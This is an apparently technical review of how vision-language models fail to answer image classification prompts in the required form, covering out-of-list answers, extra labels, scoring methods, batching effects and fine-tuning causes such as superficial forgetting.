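The following 100 replies to CIFAR-10 pictures are invented to illustrate the calculation and do not come from any model.

| Kind of reply | Example | Number | Strict credit | Lenient credit |
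|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name only | "horse" for a horse | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong listed name only | "frog" for an airplane | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two listed names, one right | "cat, dog" for a dog | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Two listed names, both wrong | "cat, dog" for a deer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right name with description | "a brown horse in a field" | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong listed name with description | "a large airplane" for a truck | 3 | 0 | 0 |
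| Right object, unlisted name | "plane" for an airplane | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Right object, unlisted name with description | "a plane on a runway" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong object, unlisted name | "goat" for a deer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **58** | **78** |

The several-label rate is 8 + 2 = 10%, the added-text rate is 9 + 3 + 2 = 14%, and the out-of-list rate is 5 + 2 + 3 = 10%. These add up to 34%, but only 32 replies broke the instruction, because "a plane on a runway" counts towards two rates. A reply can count in more than one category as long as the report also gives the number of replies with at least one fault.

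Strict accuracy is 58% and lenient accuracy is 78%. The model loses those 20 points through the form of its answers. Text inclusion would have given 75%, with full credit for all eight lists that include the right name and none for "plane". The 75% alone would not show that a third of the replies were unusable as they stood.

A program can calculate strict accuracy, but the other four figures require someone to interpret at least some replies. A judge model can interpret most of them if its prompt states the rules for lists, synonyms and broader names. People should then check a sample. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports a check of this kind, in which two authors reviewed 235 replies. The sample has to be large enough to measure rare failures. With 100 replies, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is too wide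 to distinguish a model that lists several labels in 5% of its replies from one that does so in 15%.

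## How often do newer models answer outside the class list?

With all 1,000 ImageNet names in the prompt, four models from 2024 and 2025 answered outside the list at these rates: 0.9% for InternVL3.5, 5.3% for GPT-4o, 10.5% for Qwen3-VL and 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. Kisel and colleagues measured this on the 31,250 pictures they had relabelled. They told the models to reply with the one class name from the list that best described the main subject of each picture, without explanations or other extra text.

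Kisel and colleagues counted an answer as an out-of-prompt prediction if the whole string, in lower case, matched none of the 1,000 class names. An unlisted name such as "seagull" would count, but so would "ox, barn" and "a brown ox in a field", even though "ox" is on the list. Because the rates combine plain unlisted names, extra labels and added descriptions, they do not give a rate for intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. Kisel and colleagues call all of these answers hallucinations, although a plain unlisted name fits neither category from the 2023 study.

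### Which pictures drew these answers

All four models left the list most often on pictures in which annotators had found no ImageNet class.

| Model | All pictures | One listed class | Several listed classes | No listed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 24.1% | 29.0% | 42.5% |

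None of the listed names is correct for the pictures in the last column, yet InternVL3.5 gave one for 97.5% of them. Its low rate of answers outside the list helps software that needs a valid class name, but it isn't evidence that the model recognised more. With the corrected labels and strict matching, InternVL3.5 was about 9 points less accurate than GPT-4o.

Most out-of-prompt answers were for pictures with at least one correct name in the list. Only 1,345 pictures had none, so excluding them would lower the overall rate slightly, from 5.3% to 4.8% for GPT-4o and from 26.8% to 26.1% for LLaVA-OneVision.

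Three of the models also answered outside the list more often when a picture contained several listed classes than when it contained one. For InternVL3.5 the two rates were practically equal, at 0.78% and 0.80%. The published figures don't show why the other three differed. They may have named everything they saw, since a list of names would count as out-of-prompt. Crowded pictures may also be harder, or their most prominent subject may be something ImageNet has no general class for, such as a person.

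GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL also answered outside the list more often when the original label was doubtful. On the 2,972 pictures where annotators had rejected the original label but found another listed class, GPT-4o did so 9.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% where they had kept the original label. For Qwen3-VL the figures were 14.1% and 9.4%. The main subject of these pictures may be hard to name from the list, for the original labellers as well as for the models.

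### What the answers contained

Kisel and colleagues sorted the out-of-prompt answers into four groups by comparing strings. The first group contains "partial" answers, whose words appear in a class name in any order, as "bridge" does in "suspension bridge". The second contains names from a widely used older list of ImageNet classes, which differs in places from the researchers' own list. For example, they renamed "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret" because almost all the pictures in that class show domestic animals. The third group contains abstentions, such as "I don't know", and the fourth contains everything else.

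| Model | Part of a class name | Older ImageNet name | Abstention | Everything else | "Everything else" as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 21.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 77.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 55.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 7.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 36.3% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 61.1% | 16.3% |

The last column combines these shares with the overall rates. The other percentages are shares of each model's out-of-prompt answers.

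Between a fifth and two fifths of the answers were partial or older class names. In many of these cases, the model may have recognised the object but not used the exact wording. This is uncertain because an answer counted as partial if it matched part of any class name, not just the correct one. For example, "bridge" would count as partial even for a picture of a teapot.

GPT-4o was the only model that abstained more than a few times, in about 105 of its 31,250 answers. InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision each abstained about three times, and Qwen3-VL never did.

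The paper calls the last group "Wrong", which is misleading because nobody checked these answers against the pictures before sorting them. For example, the reply "Brooklyn bridge" for a suspension bridge would be in this group.

The "everything else" group also puts an upper limit on the two failures from the 2023 study: replies with two class names, or with a class name and a description. Such replies would almost never form part of a single class name, so they would fall into this group. They could therefore make up at most about 0.7% of InternVL3.5's answers, 2.9% of GPT-4o's, 7.5% of Qwen3-VL's and 16.3% of LLaVA-OneVision's. The true shares could be far lower, since the group also contains every plain unlisted name that was not part of a class name. Counting the commas in these answers would be an easy first step towards estimating how often the models give several labels.

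### Several pictures in one request

The four headline rates were not all measured with the same number of pictures per request. Kisel and colleagues sent ten at a time to GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, which saves computation, but only one at a time to LLaVA-OneVision, whose accuracy fell sharply with larger batches. InternVL3.5 accepts only one picture per request. A preliminary test on 625 pictures, one from each class, shows how much batch size matters.

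| Model | One picture per request | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 6 (1.0%) | not possible | not possible |
| GPT-4o | 23 (3.7%) | 27 (4.3%) | 23 (3.7%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 28 (4.5%) | 44 (7.0%) | 61 (9.8%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 168 (26.9%) | 233 (37.3%) | 258 (41.3%) |

With one picture per request, Qwen3-VL gave only five more out-of-prompt answers than GPT-4o, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of 625. On the full set, with ten pictures per request, its rate was twice GPT-4o's. Much of the apparent difference between these two models therefore seems to come from sending the pictures in batches. LLaVA-OneVision had the highest rate of the models in every set-up, and the headline figure is the lowest of its rates.

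GPT-4o's two identical counts of 23 are partly luck. The researchers repeated 31 times its test with ten pictures per request, and its answers varied even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. It answered outside the list an average of 30.1 times per run, or 4.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29.0 to 31.2. If that interval is for the average, single runs typically differed from the average by about three answers, and the run with 23 was unusually low. Batching could therefore have a small effect on GPT-4o that the table doesn't show. The three open models gave the same answers every time.

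Qwen3-VL's accuracy barely changed when it answered outside the class list more often. With ten pictures per request instead of one, it gave 33 more out-of-prompt answers but only six fewer correct answers under strict matching. Many of the extra out-of-prompt answers may have been for pictures it would have got wrong anyway. LLaVA-OneVision gave 90 more out-of-prompt answers and 104 fewer correct ones, so batching seems to have also worsened its recognition or made it mix up answers between pictures.

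LLaVA-OneVision also answered outside the list more often for pictures later in the request. It did so for 23 of the 63 pictures that came first in a batch of ten, compared with 18 when it received the same pictures alone. For pictures in fifth place, the count was 25 of 63, compared with 11 alone, and for pictures in tenth place it was 33 of 62, compared with 22 alone.

The mix of pictures in a batch also affects how often models answer outside the class list. Kisel and colleagues tested 6,250 pictures, comparing randomly ordered batches with single-class batches. Grouping by class reduced Qwen3-VL's out-of-prompt answers from 734 to 470 and GPT-4o's from 324 to 155. The drop was not a real improvement in following instructions, because the models often gave every picture in a single-class batch the same label, so one valid name could cover all ten. Grouping also inflated the models' accuracy,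 so the researchers used random order in the main test.

### Shorter lists in specialist fields

Models, particularly small ones, can fail to give a valid answer even when the class list is shorter. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested models small enough to run on a device in the field, compressed to about four bits per parameter. The models had to identify animals in pictures from camera traps (automatic wildlife cameras) by choosing from 96 species names. The smallest Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, failed to answer 48.7% of the time. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters failed to answer 1.2 to 3.0% of the time. Gemma3 4B always answered, but 3.7 to 4.3% of its answers were not on the list.

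Failures to answer counted as errors, which affects how the models' accuracy compares. The 2-billion-parameter model was right on 22.8% of the camera-trap pictures and the 8-billion-parameter model on 34.2%. If the failure rates cover the same prompts, the smaller model was right on about 44% of the pictures it answered and the larger one on about 35%. The smaller model may have answered mainly the easier pictures, so these figures don't show that it recognises animals better, but overall accuracy alone is a poor guide to which model does.

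When Zhou and colleagues removed the list and asked for a scientific name, between 5.9% and 9.6% of the replies named species that do not exist, depending on the set of pictures. Most of these replies combined a real genus with an invented species name. Gemma3 4B gave nonexistent names three to eight times as often as the Qwen3-VL models.

In one particle physics study, listing the labels in the prompt eliminated most invalid answers but did not improve recognition. *Multitask Jet Analysis with Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Soualah and Amira, 2026) turned simulated data on jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into 24,000 images with ten possible labels, which were codes such as "Hbb" and "Tbqq". Without the list, four models not trained on the task gave invalid answers 88 to 100% of the time, as one would expect with such codes. With the list and a fixed output format,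 the rate fell to zero for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and for Gemma4-E4B, but only to 64.9% for PaliGemma2-3B.

The three models with no invalid answers were right only about 10% of the time, the same as guessing, which the out-of-prompt rate alone would not show. Gemma4-E4B seems to have given almost every picture the same label. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.83%, and a model that always gave one label would score 1.82%.

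Asking for a number instead of a name also produced few invalid replies in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). When choosing among options over several rounds, LLaVA models gave between 2 and 43 non-numerical replies per experiment, across eight experiments of 3,000 to 20,000 calls each, so the rate was at most 1.4%. When the models had to choose from all the options at once, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 had more trouble with the format and sometimes added explanatory text, but the paper does not give a count.

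Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, warn that text-generating models may answer outside the list or refuse to commit to an answer when classifying satellite images. They do not report how often this happens.

### Medical studies that counted extra labels or statements

Some medical studies come closer to the two failures named in 2023. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences*, Salbas and Buyuktoka (2025) showed three models 130 brain scans and asked them, among other things, to identify each scan's MRI sequence. The prompt asked for "the specific MRI sequence" without listing the options.

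Ten of the scans were ADC maps, which show how freely water moves in tissue. Claude 4 Opus answered "T2 or FLAIR" for eight of these and "T2/FLAIR" for one. These nine replies, 6.9% of the 130, each contained two names, neither of them correct. The eight replies with "or" are hedges, but "T2/FLAIR" may be a single label, since radiologists also call FLAIR "T2-FLAIR". The two radiologists who judged the replies counted all nine as misclassifications and none as hallucinations.

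They did record hallucinations in five of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 130 replies (3.8%, confidence interval 1.3 to 8.7%), but none from ChatGPT-4o or Claude 4 Opus. In one reply, Gemini justified a wrong answer by citing an "FL" marker that was not in the image. In another, it correctly identified the type of scan but brought in "hypoglycemia", which nobody had mentioned. If the image is treated as the source, the marker is an intrinsic hallucination under the 2022 survey's definitions, and the hypoglycemia is probably extrinsic. In the 2023 study's usage, both would be added description. Because the prompt did not forbid explanations and accurate additions did not count as hallucinations, the 3.8% measures unsupported statements rather than disobedience.

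A second class name can also appear in the text around a valid answer. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, had MedGemma-27b sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. They extracted its answers with two programs. One read the line containing the model's label, and the other searched the whole reply for class names in a fixed order and took the first match. The programs disagreed on 1.9% of replies for one set of images and 1.7% for another. A typical disagreement was over a reply labelled "background" whose free text mentioned "debris".

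At least that share of the replies must have mentioned a class other than the stated one. The true share could be higher, because the search stopped at its first match and would miss any class name later in its search order. Even so, this share doesn't measure how often models gave more than one label, because a reply can mention a class without giving it as an answer.

The form of the request mattered more than the number of classes. When Sinhal and colleagues asked the same model for its three most likely classes with probabilities, 0.8% and 0.4% of the replies in the two sets were unusable. When they asked for probabilities for all nine classes and told the model not to choose one, 7.6% and 7.7% were unusable. In nearly all of those failures, the model gave every class a probability of zero. The failures were concentrated in the two tissue types with the least visible texture. Similarly,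 the ImageNet models answered outside the class list most often when nothing on it suited the image.

### Frontier models from 2026

No published study appears to give an out-of-prompt rate for a leading 2026 model choosing from hundreds of class names. Kisel and colleagues considered GPT-5 but used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o because problems with OpenAI's interface made GPT-5 hard to test reliably.

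The closest evidence comes from a much easier test of whether models follow a required format. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked six models to classify breast tissue as malignant or benign. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.3, in the versions available in March 2026. Each reply also had to include a confidence score and one of five set reasons. They used 58 cases in three forms (the image, a mask showing the outlines of cell nuclei, and both together) and ran each test five times. All 5,220 replies followed the format, and no model refused.

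This is strong evidence that these models can keep to a short, fixed format, at least for this prompt. It provides little evidence about how they would handle a list of 1,000 names, where a model can fail by giving a shortened or older name, or by naming an object that has no class. A model could also follow the format without recognising the tissue. When Grok 4.2 received the image, it called every case malignant, including all 32 benign ones, judging by the majority of its five answers for each case.

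Some 2026 models still produced unwanted text. Basem and Christlein (2026), in *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, worked mainly with Qwen models, including Qwen3.6, on exam questions that contain pictures. They report, without giving a rate, that a model may find the right answer but lose credit because it adds an explanation or copies extra text. For multiple-choice questions, they avoided the problem where they could by comparing the model's scores for the letters A to E instead of generating a reply.

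## Why do models add labels and descriptions?

The best-supported explanation for added description is that models reply in the style of their training examples, even when the prompt asks for a different style. Extra labels are harder to explain because few published replies contain them. Researchers have also suggested that models stop following a required format after training on something else, that weak language models or long class lists cause problems, and that long replies drift from the image.

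### Reply styles learned in training

In training, a vision-language model receives an image, a prompt and a reference reply, and the training procedure makes that reply more probable by reducing this quantity:

loss = −log p(reference reply | image, prompt)

The training loss includes every token of the reference reply, including the opening words and the stop marker. If the reference reply is "The object is a horse.", training makes the model more likely to start with "The" as well as to produce "horse". The loss doesn't separately measure whether a reply follows instructions, so a model learns to follow format instructions only if its training examples contain such instructions and replies that follow them.

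InstructBLIP's answer, "a picture of a fish in a tank", fits this account. Dai and colleagues connected its image encoder to its language model with a small network called a Q-Former, which they first trained on captioned images. They then tuned the Q-Former on 13 datasets that included more captioning, but left out image classification to see how the model would handle unfamiliar tasks. So when Zhai and colleagues asked InstructBLIP to pick a class name, it had trained on many captions but no image classification.

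*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA-1.5, seems to conflict with that description of the model. It reports that InstructBLIP can favor short answers too strongly. When a user asked whether a scene was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, the model replied "yes". Dai and colleagues had anticipated this risk and added words such as "short" and "briefly" to some of the prompts for short-answer datasets, so that the model would not learn to answer every prompt briefly.

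Both observations make sense if InstructBLIP learned several styles, including captions and one-word answers, but had poor control over which one to use. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the poor control. First, prompts of the form "Q: … A: …" don't indicate how long the answer should be. Second, the developers left the language model unchanged, so the Q-Former's image vectors had to steer it towards a long or short reply. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on classification.

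The original LLaVA was trained mostly on full-sentence replies and did badly on benchmarks that require a word or two. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added question-answering datasets and appended the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the questions. In their example, the model was asked about the colour of a man's shirt. It replied "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" without the instruction and "Yellow" with it.

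On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, adding the question-answering data raised LLaVA's score from 809.6 to 1,197.0, and adding the format instruction raised it further to 1,323.8. The instruction made little difference on GQA, another question-answering benchmark (47.0 without it and 46.8 with it), and lowered the score on a test of open conversation from 27.7 to 26.3. None of these benchmarks tests image classification, but the MME result shows that stating the answer format in training can matter, as well as the answers.

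Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this explanation more directly. They built two versions of a training set from 5,000 photographs. In one, each question came with an instruction about the format of the answer, such as a word it had to include, and GPT-4 wrote a reply to match. The other had the same questions without the instructions, and ordinary replies. They trained models with LLaVA-1.5's design on each version, using either Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the language model.

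The test had no images. The models had to sort short texts into two classes and output only a given label. Sometimes the label was the natural one ("positive" for a favourable film review), sometimes it was meaningless ("foo"), and sometimes the two labels were swapped. The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of the reply's words that belong to the right label, and recall, the share of the label's words that appear in the reply:

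F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right label is "positive", the reply "positive" has an F1 score of 1. The reply "the movie review is positive" has an F1 score of 0.4, because its recall is 1 but its precision is only 1/4. The scoring ignores "the", and three of the other four words aren't in the label.

For both language models, the versions trained with format instructions scored higher than those trained without them. One prompt explicitly allowed only "positive" or "negative". The model trained with format instructions replied "positive", while the one trained without them replied "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". A model trained on LLaVA's original instruction data, in which Shiono and colleagues found no explicit format instructions, gave the same full sentence. Before any of this training, Llama 2 answered correctly with the single word.

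The researchers repeated the comparison with written captions instead of photographs, and format instructions helped there too, so the problem can appear without images. Training on replies written in sentences can be enough to make a language model stop giving bare answers.

Shiono and colleagues then added the 5,000 examples with format instructions to LLaVA's original data, where they made up about 3% of the mixture. F1 rose for both language models. Recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8% with Llama 2, but only from 66.9% to 67.4% with Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 result is clearer evidence about style, because that model included the right label about as often as before but added fewer extra words. With Llama 2, the added examples also improved the choice of label, since its original recall was about what random guessing between the two labels would give.

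These experiments are strong evidence that training examples influence whether a model answers in a word or a sentence. Applying the result to images requires an extra inference, although the way LLaVA-7b tended to open with "The object in the image is" in the 2023 study looks much the same. The experiments are weaker evidence about lists of labels, since the unwanted replies that Shiono and colleagues show contain one label inside a sentence.

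### Training on a single dataset

Training a model on a narrow task can further change its reply style. Zhai and colleagues tuned separate copies of LLaVA on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet for three epochs (passes through the data), then ran EMT, their classification test, on all four datasets.

They used two methods. In the first, they changed only the adapter. In the second, they also changed the language model by a method called LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix M in place and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

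M′ = M + BA

If M has k rows and d columns, B is k × r and A is r × d, with r far smaller than k or d. Training adjusts only A and B, so it needs much less computation than changing all of M.

Within each training set, every example had nearly the same text. For CIFAR-10, the question was "What is the object in the image?" and the reply was "The object is a(n) airplane." or the same sentence with another class name. The question contained no class list, so a model could do well in training without learning to use one.

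The table shows LLaVA-7b's EMT accuracy, in per cent, after one and three epochs, as judged by GPT-3.5. Bold marks the training dataset.

| Further training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.71 | 34.53 | 14.12 | 56.96 |
| Adapter, on CIFAR-10 | **90.54 → 92.23** | 47.34 → 36.24 | 34.90 → 30.76 | 20.45 → 17.10 |
| Adapter, on CIFAR-100 | 64.54 → 31.54 | **72.94 → 83.86** | 33.86 → 22.61 | 26.16 → 17.88 |
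| Adapter, on miniImagenet | 49.46 → 38.99 | 38.07 → 24.99 | **68.69 → 77.69** | 0.67 → 6.36 |
| Adapter, on MNIST | 9.20 → 9.26 | 10.38 → 9.96 | 5.88 → 6.14 | **97.21 → 98.03** |
| Adapter and LoRA, on CIFAR-10 | **89.92 → 94.59** | 0.44 → 3.06 | 15.58 → 17.90 | 0.01 → 2.80 |
| Adapter and LoRA, on CIFAR-100 | 3.29 → 2.47 | **84.46 → 92.15** | 13.17 → 14.14 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Adapter and LoRA, on miniImagenet | 8.04 → 4.41 | 4.78 → 5.14 | **88.77 → 95.34** | 0.01 → 0.24 |
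| Adapter and LoRA, on MNIST | 11.41 → 7.03 | 0.57 → 1.55 | 0.28 → 1.04 | **98.52 → 99.71** |

The bold figures partly measure each model's memory of pictures it had trained on, because the test pictures came from the datasets' training images. The other figures don't have this problem, because each model had trained on only one of the datasets.

One epoch of adapter training on one set of colour photographs raised accuracy on another in five of the six combinations, for example from 14.12% to 34.90% on miniImagenet after training on CIFAR-10. The exception was CIFAR-10 after training on miniImagenet. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gains to a better match between image vectors and words. By the third epoch, accuracy had fallen back in all six combinations, and in three it was below the untuned model's.

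LoRA fine-tuning damaged the model within the first epoch, and many of the scores were lower than random guessing would give. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, the model classified about one MNIST image in 10,000 correctly. Guessing digits at random would have been right about one time in ten, so the model must have almost stopped answering with digits.

The published replies show what it said instead. Zhai and colleagues print five CIFAR-10 answers from each of two models after one epoch on miniImagenet:

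| Correct label | Adapter only | Adapter and LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | "The object is a(n) airplane." | "The object is a(n) aircraft carrier. The object is a(n) aircraft carrier." |
| cat | "The object is a(n) cat." | "The object is a(n) black-footed ferret." |
| deer | "The object is a(n) deer." | "The object is a(n) white wolf." |
| frog | "The object is a(n) frog." | "The object is a(n) rhinoceros beetle." |
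| truck | "The object is a(n) automobile." | "The object is a(n) garbage truck." |

All ten replies reproduce the wording of the training examples, including the unresolved "a(n)". The adapter-only model still chose names from the list in the prompt, while the LoRA model used miniImagenet names that were not on it. In its first reply, the LoRA model also failed to stop after answering and gave the whole answer again.

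The language model in the adapter-only version was unchanged, yet its replies used the new wording. This result supports what Liu and colleagues suspected about InstructBLIP, and it shows that image vectors can influence the form of a reply as well as its content.

After LoRA training on MNIST, which rewarded answers that ended in a digit, LLaVA-7b responded to an image of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." It named the airplane but also gave a digit, even though the prompt listed ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

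The scores from nearest-name mapping, which a stray "8" hardly affects, suggest that the "airplane" reply was not just luck. A single reply could be, especially since "airplane" is the first name in the prompt's list.

| Test set | Judge, before and after MNIST training | Nearest name, before and after MNIST training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.71% → 7.03% | 68.10% → 61.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.53% → 1.55% | 44.87% → 42.42% |
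| miniImagenet | 14.12% → 1.04% | 28.35% → 29.03% |

Judging by the nearest-name figures, most replies still seemed to contain about as much information about the object as before, even though the model appeared from the judge's figures to have forgotten nearly everything. In this case, narrow training mainly damaged the form of the answer.

After training on CIFAR-10, the LoRA model instead answered miniImagenet questions with CIFAR-10 names, such as "dog" for 98.28% of the Tibetan mastiffs. Its answers clearly still depended on the image, because it called 75.21% of the aircraft carriers "ship" and the rest "airplane". It called 73.53% of the Arctic foxes "dog" and 17.65% "cat". These results show that the model could tell broad kinds apart, but not whether it could still distinguish a mastiff from a bulldog.

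Zhai and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which treats each next token as a class. Suppose the common classes have n_A training examples each and the rare ones n_B. In a simplified model of a neural network's last layer, the weight vectors of any two rare classes, k and k′, become identical as the imbalance grows:

w_k − w_k′ → 0 as n_A / n_B → ∞

The theory predicts that the network will stop distinguishing classes that have no examples in the new training data. This result, called minority collapse, fits an ordinary classifier that loses its old classes, but it fits the MNIST experiment poorly because the model could apparently still use names, such as "airplane", that were missing from that training.

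Models can, however, lose the ability to recognize images. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on MNIST for five epochs, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 95.36% to 11.80%. CLIP always returns one name from the list of classes, so the output format didn't cause the drop. The encoder was frozen in the LLaVA experiments, which may be why LLaVA kept more of its ability to recognize images.

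Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising objects and answering questions about them when they tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImageNet alone. They tested the model with four-option questions that required recognising an object, such as where a pictured guinea pig comes from. Accuracy fell from 38.0% to 30.6%, although the training was meant to teach the model to recognise these objects. When they mixed LLaVA's original instruction data back in, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

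### Losing the format or losing the knowledge

*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) later gave the two kinds of loss separate names. Superficial forgetting is when further training changes a model's answer style so that its replies no longer have the format a task requires. The model may or may not still have the knowledge. Essential forgetting is when the format is right but the content is wrong, which the paper takes as a sign that the model has lost the knowledge. Superficial forgetting can hide essential forgetting. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box, nobody can tell whether it knew the right option.

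Later research built on *CoIN*, a benchmark by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in which researchers train a model on eight tasks in sequence. ImageNet classification is third, and the later tasks include several kinds of question answering and one that requires the model to give an object's coordinates. After the last task, the researchers test the model on all eight again. The ImageNet prompt asks what the object is and requests a single word or phrase, but it doesn't list the classes.

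*CoIN* scores each reply in two ways. The first score compares the reply with the correct answer word for word. For the second, the language model Qwen1.5-32B judges the knowledge in the reply and disregards its form. The table shows the ImageNet results, with both scores out of 100.

| Model and score | Before the eight tasks | Just after ImageNet | After all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, exact match | 0.33 | 96.05 | 10.25 |
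| LLaVA, judged knowledge | 69 | 97 | 55 |
| Qwen-VL, exact match | 11.82 | 53.70 | 29.57 |
| Qwen-VL, judged knowledge | 78 | 86 | 77 |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly forgot how to follow instructions and lost much less knowledge. This seems right for Qwen-VL on ImageNet, where exact matches fell by 24 points and the judged knowledge score fell by only 9. Both losses were large for LLaVA, whose knowledge score fell by 42 points and ended below where it had started.

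LLaVA's starting figures also show that exact matching can be misleading. Before instruction tuning, the model matched almost no ImageNet labels word for word, yet the judge gave it a score of 69. Unlisted synonyms or broader names would explain part of that difference, because the prompt didn't tell the model which names the dataset uses. Some of the answers this benchmark counts as format failures therefore occur because the model doesn't know the dataset's vocabulary.

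Chen, Cong and colleagues tested the idea of superficial forgetting by converting 20% of each task's training examples into other formats, so that a task with one-word answers also included yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions, and short and long explanations. If a uniform answer style causes the problem, the added variety should reduce it.

On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice task that requires a letter, exact-match accuracy at the end was 2.95% with ordinary full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and 74.50% with varied styles. The judged score rose only from 73.46 to 80.25, so the model had most of the knowledge even without varied styles. The paper also shows replies that used a format from another task. A model that had just been trained on ImageNet answered a ScienceQA question with "Cucumber", an ImageNet class, much as the MNIST-trained LLaVA answered "8".

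The ImageNet results, which cover four training methods, are less clear. Two of the methods limit how new training changes the weights. O-LoRA keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles to each other, and LoTA changes only selected weights.

| Training method | Exact match, original styles | Exact match, varied styles | Judged, original styles | Judged, varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
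| Full fine-tuning | 52.35 | 65.40 | 81.79 | 81.88 |
| LoRA | 41.25 | 39.30 | 64.21 | 72.39 |
| O-LoRA | 71.85 | 67.50 | 84.67 | 86.37 |
| LoTA | 8.25 | 15.85 | 33.28 | 44.75 |

With full fine-tuning, varied styles raised the exact-match score by 13 points and barely raised the judged score, as the theory of superficial forgetting predicts. With LoRA, the exact-match score fell slightly while the judged score rose by 8 points. The gap between the two scores widened for LoRA, O-LoRA and LoTA, although it should shrink if replies are returning to the right format.

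The judge may account for part of this. Chen, Cong and colleagues found that it often gave an irrelevant "Yes" a high score, and they treat the exact matches as more reliable. They also show three ImageNet cases in which the LoRA model stopped giving valid class names after training on question answering, but gave them again when the training styles were varied. The average across all test images does not show the same improvement.

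Superficial forgetting is therefore well documented for tasks with very distinctive formats, such as letters and coordinates, but the evidence for image classification is mixed. In addition, the models in this research mostly fail by replacing one kind of answer with another, which is more like giving a caption instead of a class name than like listing several names.

### Weak language models and long class lists

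Zhai and colleagues hypothesized that LENS did badly because of its weaker language model, Flan-T5, but results from LENS's own developers count against this.

Dai and colleagues built versions of InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 and with Vicuna, a descendant of LLaMA, using the same image encoder and training method. On two open-ended question-answering benchmarks, the smaller Flan-T5 version scored 48.4% and 53.1%, while the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna version scored 49.2% and 52.2%. Flan-T5 can evidently produce short answers in a usable form after suitable training. LENS had no such training, so a weak language model could still be a problem there, but nobody has isolated its effect.

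Narrow training sometimes did less harm to models with a larger language model. After LoRA training on MNIST, LLaVA-13b scored 38.09% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.03% for LLaVA-7b. But after LoRA training on CIFAR-10, LLaVA-13b scored only 5.48% on CIFAR-100 and LLaVA-7b scored 3.06%, so the larger size helped little there.

A long class list could cause extra labels by giving the model labels to copy, as LENS apparently did for the horse.

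Accuracy can depend on the order of the class names as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues tested BLIP-2 on Caltech101, a dataset of 101 kinds of object. Its accuracy was 46.9% without a class list, 53.8% with the list in the dataset's own order and 22.3% with the list in random order. LLaVA-1.5-7B was less sensitive to order, with accuracies of 47.1%, 70.5% and 62.1% in the same three conditions. Both orders used the same pictures and names, so BLIP-2's drop must come from how it processed the text.

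This shows that a class list can disrupt an answer, but not that the list causes extra labels, because the paper doesn't count replies with several names. To test whether it does, researchers would have to vary the length and order of the list and count how often a model copies more than one name from it.

### Drift in longer replies

Once a model has started to describe an image, it may go on to mention things that are not there. Zheng, Qian and colleagues, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, studied when this happens. They asked LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 to describe 500 photographs and recorded where each object appeared in the reply:

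position score = position of the object in the reply / length of the reply

Invented objects clustered towards the end of replies. Two further experiments suggest a cause other than the common explanation that small errors accumulate as a reply gets longer. Invented objects appeared earlier when the researchers cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, and also when they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. With more sentences in the prompt, the invented objects appeared even earlier.

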